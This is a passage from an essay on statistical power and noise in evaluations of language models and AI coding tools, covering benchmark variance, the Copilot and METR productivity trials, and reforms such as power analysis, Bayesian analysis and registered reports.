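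The effects were smaller on flights from the following year. The programs kept only a third of their improvement over the starting code, and the benefit of three attempts fell from 0.0081 to 0.0022. The gaps between pairings shrank more than the noise did, so ranking the pairings on the later data would have been even harder. These results come from one task, and other tasks may have more or less variation.

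### Gains measured against an unchanged model

Running the complete evaluation on an unchanged system can show how much apparent improvement noise produces, because any gain must be false. Kaplan uses this check by comparing two samples of answers from the same model, and Xu and colleagues apply it to claims that language models can improve by training on their own answers.

Researchers increasingly judge whether a model has learned or forgotten by counting the individual problems it gains and loses. Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model in three rounds and ran a frozen copy through the same tests. With one answer per problem at temperature 0, the frozen copy appeared to gain 6 of 200 problems and lose 9, changes that a researcher could report as learning and forgetting.

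A more demanding statistic counts problems that the original model never solved in 128 attempts but the trained model solved at least once. Some researchers treat such problems as evidence of a new ability. The frozen model met this criterion on 7 of 25 problems (28%), which can happen by chance. If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average, there is a 53% chance that it fails all of its first 128 attempts and a 47% chance that it succeeds at least once in the next 128.

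Requiring two successes removed all seven false gains in one comparison, but across 110 comparisons between evaluations of the untrained model, the rate of false gains was still 5.8%. Xu and colleagues replaced the rule with a significance test for each problem, against a baseline that pooled eleven evaluations of the untrained model. When they held out each of those evaluations in turn and tested it, they found no false gains.

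They then used the test to compare several ways of training on competition mathematics. Training on a stronger model's answers improved results on 8 to 11 of the 22 problems that the original model almost never solved, depending on the seed, while the forms of self-training improved results on 0 to 2. For the 10 problems that the original model had never solved in 1,408 attempts, the difference was not significant, so the study does not settle whether self-training can create new abilities. It also covered only one model family and a short period of training.

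The results also varied with the training seed. On a second set of problems, one form of self-training raised accuracy by 4.0 points with the first seed and lowered it by 2.8 and 1.0 points with two others. A team that ran only the first seed would have reported an improvement.

On 1,163 problems of intermediate difficulty, two forms of self-training lost 88 and 106 problems that the original model had usually solved, compared with about 8 for the frozen copy. Most of the losses were therefore real, although many of the apparent new abilities could have been noise.

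### Published gains of 2 to 3 points

Suppose a paper reports that a new agent scored 2.5 points higher than the old one on 500 tasks, after one run of each. If the run-to-run standard deviation is 1.5 points and the agents are equally good, the new one would score at least 2 points higher 17% of the time and at least 3 points higher 8% of the time. The difference would have to reach 4.2 points to be significant. A true gain of 2 points would be significant only 16% of the time, and every significant estimate in the right direction would be more than twice the true gain.

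A 2.5-point gain is still some evidence of improvement. If a reader thought beforehand that the new agent was equally likely to be 2 points better or no better, this result should raise the chance that it is better to about 66%. The same average gain from nine runs of each agent would raise the chance that it is better on those 500 tasks to more than 99%. The evidence is weaker if the researchers tried several versions and reported the best one.

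A gain too small to confirm may also be real and worth having. Three successive true gains of 2 points add up to 6, which a comparison of one run each of the first and last systems would detect about 80% of the time. The rise of the best SWE-bench Verified entries to 396 solved tasks is therefore much larger than run-to-run noise, even if few individual steps were large enough to confirm.

A gain of 2 or 3 points is also stronger evidence of a real difference when the test is larger. For a system that gets half of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions right, Wang's formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.3 points between runs. A single run of each system would usually be enough to show a 2-point gain in the average score, if the claim is about those two trained models and not the methods used to train them.

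## Trials of AI coding tools with developers

A company cannot learn from benchmark scores whether its developers will work faster with an AI tool, so researchers have also run randomised trials with people. Their estimates range from 56% less time per task to 19% more. News sites, companies and bloggers have repeated both figures, often without the confidence intervals.

### One task and 95 freelancers

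In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) tested GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. In May and June 2022 they hired 95 freelancers through Upwork, an online job market, and asked them all to write the same simple web server. They gave Copilot to 45 of the freelancers, chosen at random. Thirty-five people in each group finished, taking an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without it. The Copilot group took 55.8% less time, with a 95% confidence interval from 21% to 89%.

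The confidence interval implies a standard error of about 27 minutes. By the 2.8 rule, the trial could reliably detect only savings of about 77 minutes (48%) or more, and an estimated saving below about a third would not have been statistically significant. If Copilot's true saving were 21%, a trial this noisy would give a significant result about 23% of the time, and the significant estimates would average 43%, twice the true figure. The data fit a saving of 21% about as well as one of 89%, which would mean writing the server in 18 minutes.

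All four people who took more than 300 minutes were in the control group, although the result holds without them. The comparison also leaves out the 22% of the Copilot group and 30% of the control group who never finished.

Peng and colleagues also suggest in their abstract that Copilot could help people move into software careers, because less experienced programmers seemed to gain more. The evidence for this is much weaker than for the main result. They tested eight characteristics of the people who finished, and the result for experience was not significant (p = 0.063). The results for age and daily hours of programming were significant, but would not remain so after a Bonferroni correction for eight tests.

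### Thousands of developers and a wide interval

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed three much larger trials of Copilot, run in 2022 and 2023 by Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Each company gave randomly chosen developers access before the others. The main outcome was the weekly number of pull requests, which are code changes submitted for colleagues to review. Across 4,867 developers, using Copilot raised this number by 26%, with a standard error of 10.3 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 6% to 46%, and the smallest gain that the combined data could detect with 80% power was 29%.

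Some of the noise comes from variation in developers' output. Before the trial, Microsoft's developers averaged 0.86 pull requests a week, with a standard deviation of 1.49. At Accenture, 87% of the weekly pull request counts were zero.

Low take-up made the problem worse. Suppose Copilot raises its users' output by 25%, but only 40% of the developers who get access use it. Average output then differs by 10% between developers with and without access. Dividing by 0.4 recovers the effect on users but makes the standard error 2.5 times larger. In the first two weeks at Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers with access signed up. At that rate, achieving the same power takes about 140 times as many developers as in a trial where everybody with access uses the tool. Reminder emails in February 2023 raised take-up to 42.5%, but in April Microsoft ended the trial early because developers in the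 control group wanted the tool too.

The number of developers is therefore a poor guide to precision. The manufacturer's trial had 3,054 developers, but all of them got access within about six weeks, and it carries 6% of the weight in the combined estimate, while Accenture's trial of 320 developers carries 30%. A second Accenture trial, which collapsed after layoffs hit 42% of its participants, found 39% fewer pull requests, with a standard error of 37 points. Cui and colleagues put it in an appendix, and including it lowers the combined gain to 21%.

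They also calculated a far more precise estimate, a gain of 6.2% with a standard error of 1.7 points, by tracking how developers' output changed once they started using Copilot. But developers chose when to start, so this comparison is not randomised and could be biased. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, also gain precision without randomisation, using data on 300 million work events at 718 firms. They found that gains in coding did not fully carry through to software output. With that much data, noise is a smaller worry than whether firms that adopted AI early differed from the rest in other ways.

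### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran the trial that found a slowdown. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The 136 tasks where AI was allowed took 19% longer than the 110 where it was not, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

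Because the coin flip assigned tasks, every developer worked under both conditions, as in a crossover experiment. The list of tasks was fixed before the coin flip, so AI could not change what counted as a task. AI could change the number of pull requests, however, since a developer using it might split the same work into more of them.

By chance, the tasks with AI allowed were slightly harder, and the raw averages of the two groups differed by 34%. Adjusting for the forecasts corrected for this imbalance. Forecast and actual times correlated at about 0.6, so the adjustment also reduced noise about as much as running 50% more tasks would have. This gave the trial 80% power to detect a slowdown of 25% or a time saving of 20%.

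If METR had instead split the 16 developers into two groups of eight, the smallest detectable slowdown would have been about 47%, assuming developers differed by about 20% in how long they took relative to their own forecasts. That figure might have been lower, since Becker and colleagues found that differences between developers explained little once the analysis included the forecasts.

Becker and colleagues assigned tasks at random, but that does not make their 16 developers representative of all developers, and the published interval describes only these developers' tasks. The interval became somewhat wider when the analysis also treated the developers as a sample, by repeatedly resampling developers and then tasks. The published lower limit was only 2%, so a little widening could bring zero inside the interval.

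*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, assumed that the true effect varies between trials as much as it does in medicine and economics. A repeat of METR's trial could then plausibly find that developers using AI took anything from 55% less time to 193% more, and the probability that AI slowed developers down was between 66% and 79%. Much of the width of that range comes from the assumption rather than from METR's data.

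The developers themselves believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. Peng and colleagues concluded that participants in their trial had underestimated the gain, at 35%, but that estimate lies well inside the trial's confidence interval and may have been right. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of 45 papers and reports on AI coding assistants, found that perceived gains are generally more positive than measured ones. Asking more developers for their impressions therefore does not make up for a small trial.

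### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, working on more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) presented the results as a reason to change the method in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The original developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Weighting the two groups by their precision gives a time saving of about 6% (16% less to 5% more).

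More tasks collected in the same way would have narrowed these intervals but not removed the selection bias, which worried METR more. Developers increasingly refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, and the pay had fallen from $150 to $50 an hour. In a survey, 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. AI probably helps most on the missing tasks, so the true time saving is probably larger than the estimate.

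The first trial may have had a milder form of this problem. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant's account, describes leaving out tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. Randomising tasks does not prevent this, because the developer leaves them out before the randomisation.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) examines how large a time saving selection could hide. Under assumptions that deliberately favour AI, it estimates a saving of about 20%. METR has considered randomly assigning whole developers, rather than individual tasks, to work with or without AI, which would stop developers from choosing tasks to suit the assignment. But METR expects this design to have lower power and to deter even more people from taking part.

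*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a newer METR pilot in which all participants tried to make the same AI training script run faster, each using one of two Claude models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot does not estimate the gain over working without AI, and, like the web-server trial, it is limited to one task.

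### The intervals side by side

The table gives each trial's result as the change in time per task. For the company trials, this assumes that developers worked the same hours and that pull requests stayed the same size.

| Trial | Participants | Change in time | 95% interval | Smallest saving detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2022 | 95 (70 finished) | −56% | −89% to −21% | 48% |
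| Microsoft, 2022–23 | 1,746 | −21% | −34% to −2% | 27% |
| Accenture, 2023 | 320 | −15% | −35% to +23% | 34% |
| Electronics manufacturer, 2023 | 3,054 | −35% | −58% to +42% | 54% |
| Three companies combined | 4,867 | −21% | −32% to −6% | 22% |
| METR, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 20% |
| METR, late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 33% |
| METR, late 2025, new recruits | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 16% |

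METR's first trial, with 16 developers, was about as precise as the combined result from 4,867 developers at the three companies. That combined result is compatible, if only just, with every other trial except METR's first. If METR's first trial and the company trials had measured the same effect, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 2,000 times. Noise therefore does not explain why developers saved time in the companies and lost it in METR's trial.

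The trials also differed in their tools, developers and tasks. The companies tested an autocomplete tool from 2022 and 2023 on employees' ordinary work, while METR tested chat assistants and agents from 2025 with developers who knew large, mature projects very well. Peng's freelancers wrote a small program from scratch, and Becker and colleagues think programs of that kind were common in the AI's training data. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) attributes the disagreement between Peng's trial and METR's to task complexity. This is plausible, but no trial varied complexity while keeping the developers and tools the same.

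METR looked for explanations in its own data but warned that the trial lacked the power to compare subgroups. The group with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience appeared to be about 25% faster with AI, but it contained only one developer. A second developer later reported having misstated their experience, and adding that person's tasks to the group moved the estimate to roughly zero.

Developers using AI tools were 19% slower in METR's earlier trial, while returning developers were 18% faster in the later one. The 18% saving is not statistically significant by itself, but the change between the trials is (p ≈ 0.02, treating the trials as independent). The change could reflect better tools, more practice, lower pay or a different choice of tasks.

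Smaller trials did not consistently report larger effects. The smallest found a slowdown, and the one with the most developers found the second-largest saving. However, the two largest savings came from the two least precise trials. Publication bias would produce this pattern, but so would chance with so few trials. The abandoned Accenture trial was about as imprecise as those two, and its estimate was in the opposite direction.

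### A security trial with a planned sample

Earlier trials of whether AI makes code less secure were small and had conflicting results, according to *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026). One with 47 people found less secure code with AI, another with 58 students found little difference, and a third with 25 people found more secure code with AI on the harder problem.

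Jost and colleagues calculated their sample size beforehand, which few software engineering experiments do. They needed 159 people for 80% power to detect a medium difference between three groups. They recruited freelancers on Upwork and excluded 30 who had not used the tools assigned to them, which left 53 people in each group: no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini, and the paid version. Everyone wrote a small web application with user accounts, which the researchers scored from 0 to 5 for avoiding five kinds of security flaw.

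The security analysis left out 21 applications that did not work, which reduced the sample to 138 people and the power to detect a medium effect to about 74%. Power for a small effect by Cohen's definition was under 20% even with all 159 people. After correction for comparing three pairs of groups, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 points or more between two groups. The average scores were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with the free version and 2.26 with the paid one.

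Users of the paid version had 1.54 times the odds of avoiding a flaw, with an interval from 1.06 to 2.25. That is significant on its own but not after the correction (p = 0.065), which widens the interval to roughly 0.98 to 2.4. The abstract correctly reports no significant differences between the groups, but this does not show that Gemini makes no difference to security. The corrected interval runs from almost no effect to more than double the odds. Jost and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed smaller effects.

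They did find that programming experience improved security, although the text gives its odds ratio as 1.43 and the results table gives 1.23.

### How the results reached the public

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that Peng's 55% became the most repeated productivity figure in the literature it covers. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023), an analysis of Copilot usage data, quotes 55.8% as an important finding without its confidence interval. Peng and colleagues gave the interval, but their discussion uses 55.8% alone to suggest a notable effect on economic growth. Three of the four worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

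*Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) describes the 55.8% figure as an increase in productivity, but finishing in 55.8% less time means working 2.3 times as fast. The ends of the confidence interval correspond to working 1.3 and 9 times as fast. The same paper gives Copilot's effect on pull requests at Accenture as 7.5% to 8.7%, which readers could easily mistake for a confidence interval. The interval from the 2025 analysis is more than 70 percentage points wide.

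MIT Sloan, the business school where one of Cui's co-authors works, reported that Copilot "did increase productivity". The combined interval supports an increase in pull requests but does not establish its size. Cui and colleagues write in their abstract that each experiment is noisy.

METR's results attracted the opposite headlines. In July 2026, five months after METR published the newer estimates, the Chinese news site Sina ran *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* ("AI coding lowers developers' efficiency by 19%"). If tasks take 19% longer, developers also do about 16% less work per hour, not 19% less. Domenic, one of the 16 developers, was more careful and gave the confidence interval in the first paragraph of an essay about taking part.

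When the update came out, some posts announced that new METR research had found an 18% productivity boost. Bowley corrected them in *METR's developer productivity research*, noting that METR considered the data too compromised to be reliable. The 18% estimate also came only from the ten returning developers, and its interval includes a slowdown of up to 9%.

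## Proposed reforms and the evidence for them

Researchers settle most of a study's power before they collect any data, so the most direct reforms change how studies are designed. Better analysis can stop readers from overrating a small study's result, but it cannot make the study larger. Publishing reforms target the selective publication of results, which biases the literature when studies are small and their results noisy. Researchers have measured the effects of only a few of these reforms, mostly in psychology.

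### Planning the sample

The 2006 review that found 36% average power for medium effects recommended that software engineers pay more attention to sample sizes and research designs. In practice, this means doing an a priori power analysis, which calculates the required sample size before data collection. Choosing the effect size for this calculation is difficult. Published estimates are risky because selection inflates them. Researchers can instead use the smallest effect of interest, meaning the smallest difference that would matter in practice.

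The smallest effect of interest has to come from the costs and benefits of a decision. De Oliveira Neto and colleagues point out that an effect size of 0.6 means little to a company, whereas a manager can easily act on knowing that a method takes two hours to learn and saves six hours of work per case. Suppose the licence for the tool in the debugging experiment costs as much per bug as five minutes of a developer's time. A smaller saving would not be worth paying for, so the smallest effect of interest is d = 0.25. A two-group experiment would then need about 250 developers per group for 80% power.

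Hardly any team can recruit 500 developers. A team that learns beforehand that it would need that many can still change the design or decide not to run the experiment. The next table shows how much the design matters when the true saving is 10 minutes. It assumes that half of the variance in fixing times comes from lasting differences between developers and the other half from luck with a particular bug.

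| Design | Developers needed for 80% power | Bug fixes in total |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups, one bug each | 128 | 128 |
| Two groups, four bugs each | 82 | 328 |
| Crossover, one bug under each condition | 34 | 68 |
| Crossover, two bugs under each condition | 18 | 72 |

Giving each developer more bugs to fix averages out luck, and a crossover design, in which each developer works both with and without the tool, removes the lasting differences between developers. These changes reduce the number of developers a study needs only if the tool saves everyone about the same amount of time and using it doesn't change how people work afterwards. If it does change how they work, the first half of the experiment will affect the results of the second. If the time saved varies between developers, adding developers reduces that part of the noise, but giving each one more bugs does not.

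Researchers can also reduce noise by measuring something beforehand that predicts the outcome, as METR did with its developers' forecasts.

Testing fewer hypotheses also helps. With five outcomes and a Bonferroni correction, each test uses a 1% significance level, and detecting a medium effect takes about 95 developers per group instead of 64. A team that names one main outcome in advance needs only 64 per group and can report the other four outcomes as exploratory.

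Menzies and Shepperd include low power in their list of twelve "bad smells", signs that a study of software data may have deeper problems. They put it fifth in a rough order of importance. To remedy it, they recommend that researchers analyse power in advance, be wary of searching for small effects, and neither form hypotheses after seeing the results nor adjust the analysis until something is significant. They wrote the list mainly to help authors and stress that one sign alone is no reason to reject a paper.

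### Planning a language-model evaluation

For comparisons of language models, Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed when two models answer the same ones:

questions = (2.8)² × (ω² + σ²(A)/K(A) + σ²(B)/K(B)) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference the researchers want to detect. The term ω² measures how much the true gap between the models varies from question to question. The σ² terms measure how much each model's answers vary when it tries the same question again, and K is the number of answers per question.

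Miller applies the formula to a test of 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, and assumes that the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial. With one answer per question, the minimum detectable effect is 13.2 percentage points. Two answers reduce it to about 10.5 points, four to about 9, and ten to 7.5, so most of the improvement comes from the first few answers. Unlimited answers would reduce it only to 6.6, because the noise from the choice of questions would remain.

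The same formula underlies his suggestion that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. Detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions if the models' answers contribute no noise, but nearly 3,900 if each model answers each question once, with as much noise as in the GPQA-sized example. A benchmark of 1,000 questions is therefore large enough to detect a 3-point gap only if researchers also average over many answers to each question.

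Researchers sometimes lower a model's temperature to remove answer noise, but Miller advises against this unless they want to study the model at that temperature. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature 0, it always gets a question right if that chance is above 50% and wrong if it is below. The variance of a question's score is then 1/4, the same as for a single answer at the normal temperature. Averaging many answers would reduce the variance to 1/12 at the normal temperature, but would not reduce it at temperature 0. For multiple-choice questions that a model answers without reasoning first, researchers can remove answer noise without repetition by reading off the probability the model assigns to the correct option.

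Questions that come in groups need clustered standard errors, which add a term for the correlation between scores within a group. Clustering tripled the standard error on DROP and multiplied it by 1.9 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages.

#### When more data stops helping

Each kind of extra data reduces some sources of noise and leaves others as they were.

| What researchers add | Noise it reduces | Noise it leaves |
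|---|---|---|
| Answers or runs | Changes in a system's answers | Choice of questions |
| Questions | Choice of questions and changes in answers | Judges' tastes, differences between harnesses |
| Judges | Differences in taste | Errors that the judges share |

Researchers should therefore stop adding to one source when its share of the variance is small compared with the rest. For answers and questions, there is an exact rule for the cheapest combination:

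answers per question = √((answer variance / question variance) × (cost of a new question / cost of an answer from each model))

In Miller's example, the combined answer variance of the two models is three times the question variance. If writing a new question costs 12 times as much as collecting one answer from each model, the best choice is six answers per question from each model. If a question costs a third as much as the two answers, one answer from each is enough. People who use an existing benchmark usually cannot add questions, so they can gain precision only by collecting more answers, and the number of questions limits how much they can gain.

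### Intervals, corrections and Bayesian analysis

Reporting confidence intervals takes little extra work and can change a conclusion. Miller gives a hypothetical example in which two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, are tested on three benchmarks. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH, while Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval and 2.7 on MGSM. Only Galleon's lead is statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 3.8 points on MATH's 5,000 questions. The intervals for Dreadnought's two leads include zero, partly because HumanEval has only 164 questions. Without the intervals, a reader who counted wins would pick Dreadnought.

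De Oliveira Neto and colleagues used a program to search 5,196 papers published in software engineering journals between 2001 and 2015. It found confidence intervals in only 369 papers, effect sizes in 513 and a correction for multiple tests in 125, although such reporting increased over the period. Many of the papers contained no statistics, so it is fairer to compare these counts with the 1,171 papers that used a parametric test such as the t-test. The program also counted correlation coefficients as effect sizes, and they were the most common kind, so fewer than 513 papers may have reported how large a difference was.

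Machine learning started from a similar position. *NIPS* (2018), a systematic review of papers proposing new algorithms, found that 3% of eligible papers ran a formal test against a suitable baseline and 32% gave confidence intervals. None of the papers that gave intervals explained how they were calculated or cited a method.

Software can make power calculations routine. *NLPStatTest* (Zhu, Mak and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that checks how the scores are distributed, recommends a significance test, and estimates effect size and power. Its power calculation for planning a test set is sound if the user has a defensible effect size. The tool can also estimate power after the test by resampling the study's scores, but at the study's own sample size this is observed power, which gives no information beyond the p-value.

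*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a newer tool that takes a table of results for each item and returns the difference, its interval and a p-value. It also corrects for every pair of models in the table, including pairs the user never mentions. One correction it offers is Holm's method, which sorts the p-values and uses the strictest threshold only for the smallest. With 36 pairs, the smallest must be below 0.05/36, the next below 0.05/35, and so on until one fails. Holm's method never has less power than Bonferroni, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni when all the p-values are available.

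Chandrahas reanalysed the published scores of nine language models on MMLU's 14,042 questions. Of the eight gaps between models ranked next to each other, three were not significant after the correction. The published data gave only each model's overall accuracy, so he had to treat the models as if they had answered different questions. He notes that the real number of non-significant gaps could be lower. It could well be zero, because a paired test would find all three gaps significant if the models' results correlated at just 0.3.

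A protocol can also be too strict to detect real improvements. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) proposes a strict protocol for gains of one or two points. Researchers train the old and new methods with the same seeds, calculate the gain for each seed, and test how often randomly flipping the signs of these gains would produce an average at least as large. With three seeds, there are eight combinations of signs, so the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 2/8, or 25%. The protocol therefore never declared an improvement. Du regards this as a safe default, but a test that cannot give a significant result has no power. Du expects reasonable power from five seeds upwards, but the lowest possible p-value with five is 2/32, or 6.25%, so significance at the 5% level requires at least six.

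#### Bayesian analysis

De Oliveira Neto and colleagues argue that long-term improvement requires methods beyond significance tests, and recommend Bayesian analysis in particular. A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which effects are plausible before the study, and updates it with the data.

Suppose an analyst of the debugging experiment thinks that most tools have little effect and represents this with a bell curve centred on zero and a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The experiment found a saving of 8 minutes with a standard error of 7.3. Combining the two gives an estimated saving of 5.2 minutes, with an 81% chance that the tool saves any time and a 21% chance that it saves at least 10 minutes. A manager can use these probabilities more easily than a p-value of 0.28.

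The prior also reduces exaggeration. A team that observed a saving of 19 minutes, the average among the significant results, would report 12.4 minutes, much closer to the true 10. But the same prior would lower the average across all teams from 10 minutes to 6.5, so it helps most when selection has inflated the estimates.

Bayesian models can also estimate an effect separately for each software project while pulling uncertain estimates towards the average across projects, which helps when each project has little data. These models do not replace a larger sample, because the 95% range for the debugging tool still runs from a loss of about 6 minutes to a saving of about 17. Researchers can also influence the result through their choice of prior unless they fix it in advance.

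#### Retiring benchmarks

Some datasets can no longer distinguish the systems researchers want to compare. Card and colleagues suggested dropping two GLUE tasks for this reason, and companies have stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified. Menzies and Shepperd ask researchers to justify each dataset by the research question instead of using it because others have. A replacement increases power only if it has more items or spreads the systems further apart. Researchers who move from SWE-bench Verified to the larger SWE-Bench Pro can therefore detect smaller gains, but those who move to Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has only 89 tasks, can detect only larger ones.

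### Registered reports

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and the analysis plan before collecting data. In a registered report, peers also review the plan, and the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results, if the researchers follow the plan. Over 300 journals offer this format, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*. Registered reports remove the journal's reason to prefer significant results, and reviewers can object to a small sample while there is still time to enlarge it.

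For registered reports in software engineering, a conference usually reviews the study plan and a journal reviews the finished paper. The journal Empirical Software Engineering began working with conferences in this way in 2019 (*Registered Reports*), and the first conference track followed in 2020 at Mining Software Repositories. *Registered reports in software engineering* (Ernst and Baldassarre, 2023) lists 31 plans that three conferences accepted between 2020 and 2022. Six had been published as full papers by late 2022. The format was therefore still rare, although the pandemic had delayed some studies and others had had little time to finish.

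Ernst and Baldassarre also surveyed authors and reviewers after the first track. Among the 25 respondents, all those who had participated in the track said they would submit again, though people who had chosen to take part were likely to be favourable. Six were uncomfortable with accepting a plan as a commitment to a journal paper. Some teams later recruited fewer participants than they had planned, which matters more for power because a study that falls short of its planned sample can be underpowered even if the plan included a good power analysis.

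The rules for registered reports mention statistical power but do not make it central. Under the *Call for Registrations* for the 2026 track at ICSME, a software maintenance conference, reviewers judge the soundness of the analysis, "including statistical power analysis where appropriate". Only confirmatory studies, which test a hypothesis fixed in advance, can get a commitment to publish. *Towards an OSF-based Registered Report Template for Software Engineering Controlled Experiments* (Bett, Baldassare and colleagues, 2026) compared existing templates with 37 guidelines for reporting experiments and found that no template covered them all. As the paper summarises them, the guidelines cover which population the sample comes from but not how large the sample should be, so a template could follow them all and still omit power.

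Massacci (2026), in *On the Abolition of the "ICSE Paper"*, goes further and proposes replacing the standard paper at the field's leading conference. Researchers would submit a proposal for review, and the following year anyone could submit a shorter report on carrying it out. If several teams did so for the same proposal, they would in effect run a multi-site experiment, and their samples could be combined without the usual differences in tasks and measures. That would be an easy way to organise the large replications that software engineering lacks, but it depends on teams wanting to test other people's ideas.

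#### Measured effects in psychology

*Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar non-preregistered ones.

| | Preregistered | Not preregistered |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size based on a power analysis | 55% | 23% |
| Median sample size | 216 | 116 |
| Average share of results that were positive | 69% | 68% |
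| Average effect size (correlation) | 0.29 | 0.36 |

If each study had divided its participants into two equal groups, the minimum detectable effect at the median sample size would be about d = 0.38 with preregistration and 0.52 without. This difference is the best evidence that a publishing reform is associated with higher power. It does not show that preregistration caused the larger samples, because researchers choose whether to preregister, and careful ones may do so more often. Van den Akker and colleagues also cite a study in which templates that recommended a power analysis did not lead to larger samples than templates without that recommendation.

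The share of positive results was the same in preregistered and other studies, and the difference in effect sizes was not significant, so the study gives little evidence that preregistration prevents selective analysis. By contrast, Van den Akker and colleagues cite a comparison in which the first result was positive in 44% of registered reports and 96% of ordinary papers. One plausible reason for the difference is that journals can still reject null results from studies that are only preregistered. But researchers may also choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses, which would lower the share of positive results even if bias were unchanged.

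Registered reports do not seem to lower the quality of research. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and about the same for novelty.

### Checklists and raw outputs

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, introduced a reproducibility checklist for authors in 2019. In *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), the organisers report that in 34% of responses, reviewers said the answers were useful for evaluating the paper. Papers whose reviewers found the checklist useful were more likely to be accepted, but this may be because good papers had better answers.

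A later version of the checklist, which *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) reproduces, has an item on statistical significance. Authors may answer "yes" if they give error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for their main claims. They should also state what the error bars capture, such as different starting weights or data splits. Stating this would help readers, because error bars from repeated runs do not account for the choice of test items. But authors can satisfy the item with an experiment far too small to detect the gain they claim.

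*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) makes a different criticism of the checklist, that it "verifies intention, not execution". An automated assistant can check that a paper claims to report error bars, but not that they come from real runs. This criticism is more about honesty and careless mistakes than power, since an honest and accurate paper can still have low power.

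Sharing raw outputs addresses both problems. With the result for every item, a reader can check the error bars, run a paired test and measure how often two systems disagree, which the next team needs to know for its power analysis. Miller suggests that researchers comparing models also report the difference, its standard error and the correlation between the scores. In *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*, Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019) looked for simple arithmetical and statistical errors in papers on defect prediction and found them in 22, including seven with statistical errors. They call for open data so that others can find and correct such errors.

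### Does attention raise power?

The most encouraging comparison is with information systems research, the study of how organisations use computing. According to the 2006 software engineering review, average power to detect a medium effect in that field rose from 60% in one review to 81% in a later one. If every test had compared two equal groups, this would mean an increase from about 40 to 65 people per group.

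Two measurements, with no similar field that lacked a review for comparison, do not prove that the first review caused the rise. Samples could have grown because data became easier to collect or because researchers moved from laboratory experiments to surveys. The two reviews may also have covered different kinds of papers or counted tests differently. The evidence would be stronger if papers citing the first review had larger samples than similar papers from the same years that did not cite it.

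Other fields received similar warnings and changed less. Psychologists have discussed power since the 1960s, but Menzies and Shepperd cite research that found it low and essentially unchanged over 50 years in cognitive neuroscience and experimental psychology. In software engineering, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues found hardly any power analyses up to 2015, nine years after the 2006 review. Vegas (2026) says in a conference tutorial, *How (not) to Analyze Software Engineering Experiments*, that problems with statistical methods often persist despite many years of warnings.

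Researchers may be more likely to follow guidance that takes little effort. Choosing another statistical test takes a few minutes, while doubling a sample can take months. A 2011 software engineering guide recommended non-parametric tests, and de Oliveira Neto and colleagues found that such tests became more common afterwards, though this before-and-after comparison can't show that the guide caused the change.

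### Objections and replies

#### Cost and scarce participants

Larger studies cost more, and researchers can benefit from running several small ones instead. A team with about 120 developers could run one experiment with 60 per group, which would have about 78% power to detect the 10-minute saving. It could also run four experiments with 15 per group, with a 70% chance that at least one is significant. The four experiments would give the team more papers but give readers less reliable results. The significant ones would report an average saving of 19 minutes, and if the tool were useless, the chance of at least one false positive would be 19% instead of 5%.

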